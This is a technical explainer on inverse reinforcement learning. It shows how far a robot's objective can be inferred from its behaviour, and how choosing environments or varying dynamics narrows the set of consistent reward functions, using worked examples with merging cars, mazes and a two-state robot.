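# Inferring a robot's objective from behaviour in environments that reveal little about trade-offs

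## How behaviour reveals a robot's objective, and when it does not

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal or a robot. A robot usually has an objective, which is a rule that scores its behaviour, and it picks the actions that bring the highest total score. Anyone who knows the objective can work out what the robot will do in a situation it has never faced. But most people who deal with robots see only their behaviour, and have to infer the objective from it.

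How much an observer can learn about a robot's objective from its behaviour depends on the environment. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, give the example of a self-driving car on a highway with no other cars nearby. The car keeps to its lane and drives at the speed limit. It would do this whether its objective put speed far above distance from other cars or far below it, because on an empty road it never has to trade one for the other. A passenger could ride along for a week without learning whether the car is aggressive or defensive. Then the car has to change lanes quickly in traffic to make a right turn, and it brakes suddenly to merge behind another car. A passenger who knew that the car's objective favours safety over efficiency would have expected this. Other passengers, as Huang and colleagues put it, may be surprised and possibly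 frightened.

### The objective as a weighted sum

The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process. At each step the robot is in a *state* (for a car, its position and speed and those of the cars around it) and takes an *action*, such as braking, which leads to a next state, possibly with some randomness. A *policy* is the rule that gives the robot's action in every state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. The *objective*, which most of the literature calls the reward function, gives each step a score. The *environment* is everything else, including the layout, the available actions and their effects. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) likewise defines an environment as a Markov decision process without its reward function.

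It is common to write the objective as a weighted sum. A *feature*, φ, measures one aspect of behaviour, such as time lost or closeness to another car, and a *weight*, w, fixes how much one unit of that feature counts:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action, and a negative weight is a penalty. Adding up each feature along a trajectory ξ gives a list of feature totals, Φ(ξ), though many models discount later steps. The trajectory's score is w · Φ(ξ), the sum of each total times its weight. The robot takes the highest-scoring trajectory that the environment allows. The ratio between two weights is a trade-off, such as how many seconds the car will give up to stay one unit further from its neighbour.

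The linear form is less restrictive than it looks because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the features themselves can be as complex as one likes. A more serious assumption is that the observer knows which features the objective includes. This matters in practice because someone who has never thought of passenger comfort as a feature will attribute a slow turn to caution about other cars. Huang and colleagues do not address how people and robots might come to agree on the features, leaving that to later work.

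### What one choice rules out

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Stuart Russell with introducing inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace related ideas back to Kalman's 1964 work on control systems and to econometric models of the 1980s that recover people's preferences from their choices over time.

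The central step is a single inequality. Suppose the robot takes trajectory ξ when it could have taken ξ′. If it maximises its score, then

w · Φ(ξ) ≥ w · Φ(ξ′), or equally w · (Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0.

The observer can measure both sets of feature totals, so only the weights are unknown. The inequality rules out half of the space of possible weights. Each alternative that the robot passed up adds another inequality, though some rule out nothing new. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the *consistent set*, which contains all the objectives under which the robot would have chosen the behaviour it showed. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this set the behavioural equivalence class. They also restate Ng and Russell's version for robots whose actions have uncertain effects. In that version, the observer compares the expected feature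 totals of the action taken in each state with those of each alternative, assuming that the robot follows its usual policy afterwards.

In an invented example, a car has to move into the right lane, where another car is driving. It can speed up and merge in front, which loses 0 seconds and has a closeness of 1, or slow down and merge behind, which loses 4 seconds and has a closeness of 0. Let p ≥ 0 be the penalty for each second lost and q ≥ 0 the penalty for one unit of closeness. Merging in front then scores −q, and merging behind scores −4p. The car merges in front, so −q ≥ −4p, which means q ≤ 4p. Its objective therefore penalises one unit of closeness no more than 4 seconds of delay.

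Without the other car, the options are to merge at once, with totals (0, 0), or to dawdle and merge later, with totals (4, 0). The car merges at once, so 0 ≥ −4p, or p ≥ 0. Again leaving ties aside, this choice shows only that time matters to the objective. It gives no information about the closeness penalty q, because the two options do not differ in closeness.

On a graph with p along the bottom and q up the side, the merge in front leaves the wedge below the line q = 4p, while the merge into the empty lane leaves the whole quadrant. Since only the ratio affects what the car does, a single scale is enough to draw the consistent sets, with the car's other possible choice added for comparison:

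```
q/p, in seconds          0    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
merged in front          |===================|
merged behind                                |===================>
merged into empty lane   |=======================================>
```

More observations can narrow the range. Suppose the same car meets a second gap, where merging behind would delay it by only 2 seconds, and it merges behind. Then q ≥ 2p, and the two observations together put the penalty for closeness between the penalties for 2 and 4 seconds of delay. Amin and Singh state the general rule that the set of objectives consistent with behaviour in several environments is the overlap of the sets from each, so it can shrink but never grow. A thousand more merges into an empty lane would not shrink it, because each yields the same inequality. An environment is *informative* when different candidate objectives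 lead to different behaviour in it, and repeating observations in an uninformative one does not narrow the set.

How much a single run reveals about a robot's objective can depend on where the robot starts. Brown and Niekum give the example of a grid of six cells, some white and some grey, in which the robot heads for an end cell in the upper left corner. The robot's full policy shows that both colours carry a penalty, and that the penalty for grey is large enough to make the robot avoid the grey cell when it starts from the top right. A single run from the top right cell would be as informative as the full policy. A single run from another cell shows only that neither colour earns a reward and that grey is no better than white, so the two colours could still count the same.

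Even the best observations leave some ambiguity. Doubling both p and q does not change what the car does, and if both are zero, every option is equally good, so any behaviour is consistent with that objective. Amin and Singh distinguish these harmless ambiguities of representation from those that a better choice of environments can remove. An objective therefore counts as *identifiable* if the observations rule out all others except the all-zero objective and those that produce the same behaviour in every environment.

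### Copying a robot and predicting it

A large consistent set may not be a problem for an observer who only wants to copy the behaviour. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng considered tasks such as driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how the different considerations trade off, and looked for a way to learn from an expert instead. Rawat and Rust summarise the result by saying that a learner that matches the expert's expected feature totals can imitate the expert, although the totals do not single out the expert's weights. This works because a trajectory's score depends only on its feature totals and the weights, so two drivers with the same totals get the same score under *any* weights, including the true ones that the learner never found. A learner that copies the merge into the empty lane therefore scores as well as the original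 car, no matter how wrong its estimate of q is.

Prediction in a new environment requires more, because the environment offers new combinations of feature totals, and objectives that led to the same choices before may now lead to different ones. Suppose an observer has seen only the first merge in the invented example and knows that q ≤ 4p. If merging behind would now delay the car by 6 seconds, she can predict that it will merge in front, because q is also below 6p. If merging behind would delay it by 3 seconds, she cannot predict its choice, because the consistent set includes both q = 2p, with which the car would merge in front, and q = 3.5p, with which it would merge behind. An observer who has seen only the empty lane can predict neither case. Prediction therefore does not require the exact weights, as long as every objective in the consistent set leads to the same choice. A history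 of routine driving does not guarantee this for cases where goals conflict.

The argument for recovering an objective is that it carries over to changed environments better than a policy does. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, note that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function still applies. Rawat and Rust describe a demonstration by Fu and colleagues (2018) with a four-legged "ant". One learning method matched the expert's behaviour in a way that mixed the reward up with the training environment, and its ant failed completely when two of its legs were disabled in the test. A second method tried to separate the reward from the environment's dynamics, and its ant developed a new crawling gait.

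Economists have met the same problem with people. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied so little that past sales cannot directly show how buyers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), in work that Rawat and Rust discuss, estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what they would do under other rates. This method can answer questions that past sales alone cannot, but it relies on assumptions about preferences and beliefs that are hard to verify. An inferred objective carries over to new settings only as far as the observations or the assumptions determine it. Rawat and Rust see the same danger in self-driving cars. If a learner infers a reward from city driving without separating the preferences from the way city traffic moves, the resulting car may do well in the city and fail in the countryside.

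A passenger doesn't need to imitate the car, only to predict what it will do at the next difficult merge, which will not be quite like any she has seen. An owner deciding whether to send a delivery robot into a new neighbourhood has the same need, as does a safety inspector, who sees a machine on a limited set of test routes and has to judge how it will behave everywhere else. If the test routes are all like the empty highway, the aggressive car and the defensive one could both have a perfect record on them. Huang and colleagues ask only that people understand the trade-offs qualitatively, well enough to anticipate the robot, so none of them needs to write the objective down.

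### Who is modelling whom

In most work on IRL, the observer is a machine and the agent is a person. In Arora and Doshi's leading example, a self-driving car that has to merge onto a congested freeway models the driver already in the lane, and it can learn from recorded trajectories of earlier merges how a typical driver balances safety and speed. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh factors such as traffic, distance and scenery when choosing a route.

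Huang and colleagues swap the roles, so that a person watches a robot and infers what it is optimising. The inequalities are the same in both directions, but they can fail for different reasons. They all rest on a *behavioural model*, the observer's assumption about how an objective produces behaviour, and the version above assumes perfect optimisation. When a machine watches a person, the agent may not meet this assumption, because people make mistakes. A driver who merges in front of another car through inattention reveals nothing about how much they value keeping their distance, but the strict inequality would still rule out their true objective.

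A robot may well come close to optimising its objective, but a person watching it may not be able to apply the inequality exactly. To do so, she would have to know the feature totals of every trajectory the car could have taken and notice when the one it took was even slightly worse than the best under some candidate objective. Huang and colleagues doubt that people can do this, because people do not see the exact state of the environment and cannot necessarily tell a perfect trajectory from a nearly perfect one. The consistent set is therefore what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the robot's behaviour, and what people actually conclude has to be determined empirically.

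## A maze whose walls the observer can move

Even a perfect reasoner who watches a robot in one environment is left with a set of reward functions consistent with its behaviour, often a large one. Amin and Singh asked how far an observer could shrink this set by choosing the environments. Their observer sets up an environment, watches an agent act optimally in it, and repeats this with new environments until she can work out the agent's reward function, which stays the same throughout. An experimental psychologist does something similar with a mouse and a series of mazes. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit this line of work with the first study of identifiability in IRL.

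All the environments share the same d states, and the reward function gives each state s a number R(s), which the agent collects whenever it arrives there. Each state is a separate feature in the weighted sum, so the observer has d weights to find. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. In the main version of the problem, the observer sees the agent's whole policy rather than just a single run.

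### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that does not

Some of the ambiguity in a reward function comes only from the way people write rewards down. Rescaling is one case, as with p and q for the merging car. Adding the same constant to every state also changes nothing, because the agent then collects the extra amount at every step, whatever it does. (This depends on runs that never end. If a task stopped once the robot reached its goal, a bonus for every step would be a reason to dawdle.)

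An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore behaves the same as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh use the second version as the standard form. They subtract the lowest reward from every reward and divide by the gap between the highest and the lowest, so the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. They prove that two reward functions produce the same behaviour in every environment exactly when their standard forms are the same.

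A constant reward function, like the all-zero objective, fits any behaviour, so it stays in the consistent set after any number of experiments. No algorithm is guaranteed to recognise an agent with a constant reward, because that agent might behave exactly like one rewarded for reaching state 3. An algorithm that answered "constant" would then be wrong about every agent that is rewarded for reaching state 3. Amin and Singh therefore require the observer to find the standard form of the reward function only if it is not constant, and accept any answer if it is.

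Amin and Singh group scaling, shifting and the constant reward together as *representational unidentifiability*, which they regard as superficial. Whether the true rewards run from 1 to 4 or from 0 to 1 is a matter of units, and knowing the answer would not help predict the agent. A sequel by Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes what remains after identification as "merely representational and of no real consequence". The justification for dismissing the constant reward is more practical, since people who study an agent's behaviour usually believe that it has a goal.

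*Experimental unidentifiability* is the ambiguity between reward functions that would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in any the observer has tried. For example, the aggressive car and the defensive car behave the same way on an empty highway. The observer can remove this ambiguity if she can find and build an environment in which the reward functions lead to different choices. Such an environment always exists if the functions have different standard forms.

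Earlier work had mostly used a rule of thumb to choose among the reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Such a rule selects one reward function without eliminating the others, and the next experiment may show that the selected one is wrong.

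### Whether the agent values y

Amin and Singh illustrate the difference with a small grid that has walls between some of its cells. From every cell, the agent takes the shortest route to a cell x and stays there. This policy fits a reward at x alone. It also fits a smaller additional reward at another cell, y, which the agent passes through whenever one of the shortest routes to x does.

The observer can find out whether y has a reward by adding walls. Closing off x would be enough, for instance, because an agent with no reward at y would have no reason to go and stay there. Amin and Singh use two further layouts. The agent's behaviour in one shows that y has a reward. In the other, x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y.

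This last choice puts a number on the trade-off. Take the discount factor of 0.8 that Amin and Singh use in their simulations, and ignore any rewards on the way. The choice then implies that

0.8⁴ · R(y) ≥ 0.8¹¹ · R(x), so R(y) ≥ 0.8⁷ · R(x) ≈ 0.21 · R(x).

The agent keeps collecting rewards after it arrives, but this multiplies both sides by the same factor, which cancels. So y is worth at least about a fifth of x. The original layout gives an upper limit, because there the agent left y to reach x. If x was three steps from y, staying at y would have brought rewards two steps sooner, so leaving implies that R(y) ≤ 0.8² · R(x) = 0.64 · R(x). Detours of other lengths would narrow the range further, just as gaps of different lengths did for the merging car.

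### An experimenter without restrictions

Amin and Singh first consider an "omnipotent" experimenter, who can set the probability that any action leads from any state to any other. Her method has two stages and needs only two actions.

The experimenter first finds the best and worst states. She pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to that state's partner. If the agent stays in state 5 when it could move to state 9, then R(5) ≥ R(9). Because she sees the whole policy, one experiment compares the states in every pair and eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. She then pairs up the remaining candidates and repeats the process. With 100 states, seven rounds find the best state, and seven more, in which she keeps the less valuable state of each pair, find the worst.

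She then makes the best and worst states impossible to leave and measures every other state against them. In each of those states s, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. On the standard scale, the gamble is worth 1 − α and staying is worth R(s), so R(s) is at most 1 − α if the agent gambles and at least 1 − α if it stays.

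Suppose the true value of R(s) is 0.3. When the gamble has a 0.5 chance of reaching the best state, the agent takes it, so R(s) is at most 0.5. When the chance is 0.25, the agent stays, so R(s) is at least 0.25. At 0.375 it gambles again, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.375. Each choice halves the range, and the observer can run this binary search in all the states at once, with a different α in each.

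Seven halvings bring the range below 0.01, so for 100 states the procedure takes 7 + 7 + 7 = 21 experiments. In general, the number of experiments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where ε is the largest error the experimenter will accept for any state. The gambles also let her separate any two different standard forms. If two forms agree on the best and worst states but one values some other state at 0.3 and the other values it at 0.4, she can offer the robot a choice between that state and a gamble worth 0.35. The robot will choose the gamble under the first form and the state under the second.

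Health economists put much the same choice to people. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* describes the standard gamble, in which a respondent compares living in a given state of health with a gamble between perfect health and immediate death. The value of that state is the probability of perfect health at which the respondent finds the two options equally good. Both procedures assume that the chooser weighs outcomes by their true probabilities. But people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones, so running the binary search on a person would partly measure how that person weighs probabilities.

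The count of 21 also depends on seeing the whole policy. In the knockout stage, a single run never leaves its own pair of states, so an experimenter who saw only runs would need a separate one for each comparison, or nearly 900 runs for 100 states. The search also treats every choice as correct, so one mistake by the agent permanently sends the search into the wrong half. Agents that choose with some randomness need a different theory, which *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) develops.

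Amin and colleagues later found a shorter method for an experimenter who can add rewards. In each state, the agent can stay or move to a single reference state, and the experimenter varies a known bonus or penalty for staying until the agent switches. This bonus or penalty replaces the gamble and also provides a unit of measurement. The experimenter no longer needs to find the best and worst states first, and the number of experiments does not grow with the number of states.

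### Choosing from a limited set of environments

No real experimenter can change an environment at will. A psychologist can move the walls of a maze, but she cannot make a mouse step directly from one corner to the opposite one. Amin and Singh acknowledge that such control is unrealistic. They use the omnipotent experimenter to show that the ambiguity comes from the choice of environments and not from IRL itself, and then consider an experimenter who has a fixed set of environments to choose from and can run only a few experiments.

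This restricted experimenter needs a way to compare environments before she tries them, and Amin and Singh use volume. Each candidate reward function is a point in a d-dimensional box. The consistent set is a flat-sided region of the box, and each experiment may cut off part of it. If the experimenter initially finds some candidates more plausible than others, she can give their part of the box more weight.

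The observer chooses environments greedily, looking only one experiment ahead. For each available environment, she works out what the agent would do there under every candidate objective still in the set, and how much of the set's volume she would remove by seeing it. The environment's score is the smallest of these amounts, which is zero for an empty highway. She runs the environment with the highest score, updates the set and repeats the process.

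The volume removed is *submodular*, meaning that it has diminishing returns. An observation never removes more volume later than it would have removed earlier, because it rules out the same candidates whenever it comes, and some of them may already be gone. Suppose that the ratio q/p for the merging car lies between 0 and 8. Learning that it is at most 4 removes 4 units of that range, but only 1 unit if the observer already knows that it is at most 5. Greedy rules do badly when two steps are useless separately and valuable together, which cannot happen when returns diminish.

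Let OPTₙ be the volume that the best possible strategy is guaranteed to remove in n experiments, whatever the agent's reward function. Because experiments have diminishing returns, Amin and Singh can prove that the greedy rule removes at least OPTₙ − ε in n · ln(OPTₙ/ε) experiments.

The proof bounds the gap between OPTₙ and the volume removed so far. Some n environments would together close this gap. Because returns diminish, at least one environment would immediately close at least 1/n of it, even if the agent's behaviour there were as uninformative as possible. The greedy rule picks an environment at least as good as that one, so each experiment leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/n of the gap. After B experiments, the gap is at most OPTₙ · e^(−B/n). The greedy rule therefore needs at most 24 experiments (5 · ln 100, rounded up) to remove at least 99% of what the ideal strategy removes in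 5.

Amin and Singh adapted this proof from *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (Guillory and Bilmes, 2010), which studies how to choose questions greedily when the number of hypotheses is finite. Possible reward functions, by contrast, form a continuum. The guarantee covers the worst case. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) deals mainly with the average case, for which the experimenter needs a prior probability for each possibility.

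However, volume is an imperfect measure of what an observer wants to know. A consistent set can have almost no volume because it is thin in one direction, yet be long enough in another that the robots at its two ends behave quite differently. The guarantee is also relative to the available environments. If they all resemble the empty highway, OPTₙ is close to zero, and the greedy rule can match it without learning anything.

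### Results from simulated mazes

Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on 10-by-10 grids in which the experimenter could place walls. One cell was worth 10 to the simulated agent, five were worth 1 and the other 94 were worth nothing. The learner had to work out which cells were valuable and that five of them were worth a tenth of the best one. Amin and Singh measured error as the largest mistake about any cell's value, over 20 simulations.

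As a baseline, they looked for the best result a learner could get from a single maze. They generated 100 random mazes and applied Ng and Russell's rule of thumb with various settings, for a total of 1,300 variants by their count. Even the best had an error above 5, large enough to put the most valuable cell at less than half its true worth.

The other learners saw a new maze in every round. One drew mazes uniformly at random, including each possible wall with probability one half, so nearly all were about half full of walls. Another drew more varied mazes, with a different density of walls for each row and column. The greedy learner sampled ten of these varied mazes in each round and picked the one with the largest estimated reduction in volume. It estimated the volumes from 1,000 sampled reward functions because calculating them exactly was infeasible, so the guarantee does not strictly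 apply to the tested version.

After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's error was 0.27, while the better of the two random learners still had an error of 0.97. The greedy learner had reached that level after 16 mazes. The gap matters because five of the six valuable cells are worth only 1, so a learner with an error of 0.97 may have missed one of them almost entirely, which an error of 0.27 rules out. The random learners also seemed to stop improving. Amin and Singh suggest that these learners may already have received all the information that their usual kinds of maze could give, much as an observer learns nothing new from the thousandth merge into an empty lane.

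The constant reward appeared in these simulations too. After each round, every learner used an extended version of Ng and Russell's rule to pick one reward function from those consistent with the behaviour, with a penalty on large rewards to keep the answer simple. When Amin and Singh raised the penalty to about 1, the rule returned zero for every cell. With smaller penalties, the results were much the same as before.

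These results come from perfectly optimising agents and a learner that solves large systems of inequalities. They are evidence about what behaviour in well-chosen mazes can reveal, but not about how much of that a person would notice.

### When the observer cannot choose

Most observers cannot move the walls at all. A passenger, for example, cannot choose the traffic. Amin and colleagues concede in their sequel that choosing tasks freely is a strong assumption, and they also analyse a learner that has to accept whatever tasks arrive. The learner acts on behalf of a person whose reward function it does not know. In each task, it guesses that her reward function is the one at the centre of the region of remaining candidates, and does what would be best under that guess. If the result is nearly as good as her own choice would have been, she says nothing. Otherwise she demonstrates what she would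 have done, which rules out every candidate on one side of a cut through the centre.

If d weights are unknown, the person makes at most on the order of d² · log(d/ε) such corrections, however unhelpful the sequence of tasks, where ε is now the loss the person will tolerate. For two weights between −1 and 1, suitably scaled features and a tolerance of 0.1, the paper's formula allows at most 48 corrections. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) corrections in the worst case.

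This learner may never identify the reward function, and it may not need to. If the same task arrives every day, the learner finds out nothing new after the first demonstration, but copying that demonstration is enough. However, it makes its mistakes in real tasks, and the bound limits their number but not their severity. An experimenter who chooses the environments can arrange for the mistakes to happen in a test maze instead.

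Some parts of a reward function stay hidden in any realistic set of environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the world, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments can identify the full reward function. A delivery robot whose objective awards points for sunshine gets them whatever it does, so its behaviour cannot reveal them. An omnipotent experimenter could expose them by giving the robot control over the weather. Without that control, the points don't affect the robot's choices, so an observer who only wants to predict its behaviour can ignore them.

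*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) returns to the restricted experimenter, this time with noisy agents. It replaces volume with *regret*, the reward lost by acting on the inferred objective instead of the true one, which is closer to what an observer cares about. The paper bounds this regret in the worst of the available environments. The experimenter first tries all the environments in turn, then picks whichever is expected to give the most new information. After this warm-up, the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of runs and does not depend on the number of available environments.

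In tests with sets of 100 random mazes, a version without the warm-up took 20 runs to reach the regret that took 100 runs when the experimenter cycled through the mazes. The version with the warm-up, the one the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60 runs. The method often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the noisy agent wandered evenly, which showed that the cells it could reach were all worth the same. Careful selection brought no advantage in a separate test with sets of ten environments that all revealed the same things about the reward.

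For environments outside the available set, regret has a second component that more runs cannot reduce. It comes from parts of the reward function that matter in the new environment but that none of the available ones reveal. Teachers face a similar limit. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) explains that examples from a single layout can leave an ambiguity that leads to failures in another. If a safety inspector's test routes never make the car trade speed against distance, the inspector will have to find a route that does to learn how it weighs the two.

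## The same robot observed under two sets of dynamics

Amin and Singh's agents always took the best action, so their behaviour in a maze showed which action was best in each state but not how much better it was than the others. Many robots and most people are less consistent. Suppose a robot takes the left path on 73 days out of 100 and the right path on the rest. If the observer knows how differences in value affect how often the robot picks each path, she can work out how much better the left path is for it. Cao and colleagues showed that such an observer can often recover the whole reward function, up to a constant, by watching the robot under only two sets of *dynamics*, the rules that determine where each action leads.

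### An agent that chooses with some randomness

The agent in this work has an objective with *entropy regularisation*. On top of its rewards, it collects a bonus at every step for keeping its choices varied. The bonus is a noise parameter λ times the entropy of the choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. Engineers often add such a bonus when they train robots, because it encourages exploration. The best policy for the combined objective gives each action the probability

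π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ),

where Q(s, a) is the total that the agent can expect, later bonuses included, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Every action has some chance, and better actions have a higher one. As λ shrinks towards zero, the agent turns into a perfect optimiser.

Comparing two actions and taking logarithms gives

λ · log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b).

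The noisy agent's choice frequencies reveal the size of the right-hand side, whereas a perfect optimiser's choices reveal only its sign, so each comparison now yields an equation instead of the inequality in section one. The merging car illustrates this, with λ = 1 and each merge treated as a separate choice. When merging behind would delay the car by 4 seconds, it merges in front 88% of the time, so 4p − q = log(88/12) ≈ 2. When the delay would be 2 seconds, it merges in front only 27% of the time, so 2p − q ≈ −1. The two equations give p = 1.5 and q = 4, which makes one unit of closeness as bad as about 2.7 seconds of delay. A perfect optimiser's choices at the same two gaps would only place this figure between 2 and 4.

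This precision requires a lot of data. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state, and that she also knows the discount factor, the dynamics and λ.

Economists use the same formula but assume that the agent always takes the action that is best for it at that moment, and that its preferences include small random shocks nobody else can see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that for suitable shocks the two accounts lead to identical behaviour. Data on choices therefore cannot show which account is right, and an observer who only wants to predict the agent does not need to know.

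### What one set of dynamics leaves open

Even exact frequencies do not determine the reward function, because Q combines the immediate reward of an action with the value of the state it leads to. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give the simplest case in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that moves from location A to location B may like B or dislike A.

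Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes this ambiguity exactly. Take any policy π that gives every action some chance, and let v be *any* function that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function leads to the policy π and makes v(s) the total that the agent expects from state s onwards:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the states to which the action may lead. To see where the formula comes from, write V(s) for the agent's expected total from state s. The rule for choice probabilities implies that λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and Q(s, a) is f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]. Rearranging gives the formula, so every reward function that produces the policy has this form.

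The proof also has to show that the agent's values under f equal the chosen v. The gap between the two in each state depends only on discounted gaps in the states that follow, so the largest absolute gap is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, that gap must be zero.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward function has n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

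A robot with two states, A and B, and two actions, *stay* and *switch*, is enough to see the problem. The discount factor is 0.5, λ is 1, and the robot chooses each action half of the time in both states. Since log π is the same everywhere, it only adds a constant, and the rest of the reward is v(s) − 0.5 · v(s′). If v is 0 in both states, the reward is the same for every action, and the robot has no preferences at all. If v is 0 in A and 2 in B, the formula gives a very different reward function:

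| Reward, up to a constant | Stay in A | Switch from A | Stay in B | Switch from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, from v = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tilted, from v = (0, 2) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Under the tilted reward, the robot is better off in B. However, switching from A carries a penalty equal to the value of moving to B, and switching from B brings a bonus that exactly offsets the loss from leaving. The robot therefore splits its choices evenly under either reward, and an observer could not learn whether it values B, however long they watched.

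Adding reward in this way is known as *potential shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state leaves the optimal policies unchanged under any dynamics. The tilted reward differs from the flat one by such a term, with −v as the potential. The guarantee for all dynamics requires the term to depend on the state the robot actually reaches, but the tilted reward depends only on the current state and the chosen action. As long as the switch works, a term based on the state reached and one based on the chosen action give the same reward.

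### Breaking the switch

Now suppose the switch stops working and the robot knows it will stay where it is whatever it does. Under the flat reward, it still has no reason to prefer either action. Under the tilted reward, trying to switch from A still lowers the reward by 1 but no longer leads to B, so the robot chooses to stay with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. In B, it tries to switch 73% of the time, because the attempt still earns the bonus. Raising the discount factor to 0.9 also separates the two rewards, because the robot then gives future rewards more weight and, under the tilted reward, tends to go to B and remain there.

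| How often the robot chooses to switch | Flat reward | Tilted reward, in A | Tilted reward, in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch works, discount 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Switch fails, discount 0.5 | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| Switch works, discount 0.9 | 50% | 69% | 31% |

An observer can also work backwards from these frequencies to the tilted reward. When the switch fails, both actions lead to the same state, so the 73 to 27 split in A means that the reward there is log(73/27) ≈ 1 higher for staying than for switching. When the switch works, the robot chooses each action equally often, so the better prospects in B must offset this difference: 0.5 · (v(B) − v(A)) = 1. Therefore v(B) − v(A) = 2, and Theorem 1 gives the rest of the tilted reward.

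Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises this. Suppose an observer knows the policies that the same reward function produces in two environments, which may differ in their dynamics, their discount factors or both. If the pair is *value-distinguishing*, at most one reward function, up to a constant, fits both policies. To test this condition, look for functions w and w̃ that satisfy

w(s) − γ E[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃ Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

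for every state and action, where the tildes mark the second environment. The left side is a change to the reward that does not affect behaviour in the first environment, and the right side is one that does not affect behaviour in the second. The pair is value-distinguishing if the two sides can match only when w or w̃ is constant. The working and the broken switch pass the test. Pairs of environments that share an uncontrollable feature, such as Rolland and colleagues' weather, fail it, because points for sunshine affect behaviour in neither.

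Amin and Singh's omnipotent experimenter needed 21 experiments for 100 states. Two environments can be enough here because each gives exact frequencies, and the known λ also fixes the scale of the reward.

A pair can meet the condition and still have little practical use. As Cao and colleagues point out, the observer must solve a system of linear equations, and if the system is poorly conditioned, small errors in the measured frequencies lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose the switch in the second environment fails only once in a hundred attempts. The pair is still value-distinguishing, but under the tilted reward the robot in A now stays 50.13% of the time. Telling this apart from an even split at two standard errors takes more than 600,000 choices, compared with 19 when the switch is completely broken.

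Simulations by Villin and colleagues show that varied dynamics can matter a lot when data are limited. They generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, showed each learner 100 runs by a noisy agent, and tested what it had learned under 1,000 new sets of dynamics. When the learner had seen only one set of dynamics, its loss in the worst new one was 0.18. When it had cycled through ten sets that were about equally different from each other, the loss was 0.03. A learner that copied the agent's behaviour under one set of dynamics had a loss of 0.15, slightly lower than that of the learner that inferred a reward from the same behaviour. An inferred reward therefore transferred better than a copied policy only when the learner had seen enough variety. When some of the ten sets were near-duplicates and others were unusual, cycling through them reduced the loss only to 0.20, about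 the same as copying.

### Without a second environment

An observer with only one environment can replace the missing data with an assumption. Econometricians often assume they know the reward of one action, called the *anchor action*, in every state. Kang traces this approach to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). If the observer of the two-state robot knows that staying has zero reward in both states, only the flat reward remains possible.

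Other methods select one reward function from the consistent set. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may change over time, where the function v can be chosen freely at every time step. They choose the reward function that changes least often, or the one that needs the fewest features. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one with a least-squares rule and bounds the error in estimating it from limited data. Like Ng and Russell's rule of thumb, these rules choose one reward function without ruling out the others. Even if the robot really has the tilted reward, the simplest explanation of its behaviour is that it has no preferences.

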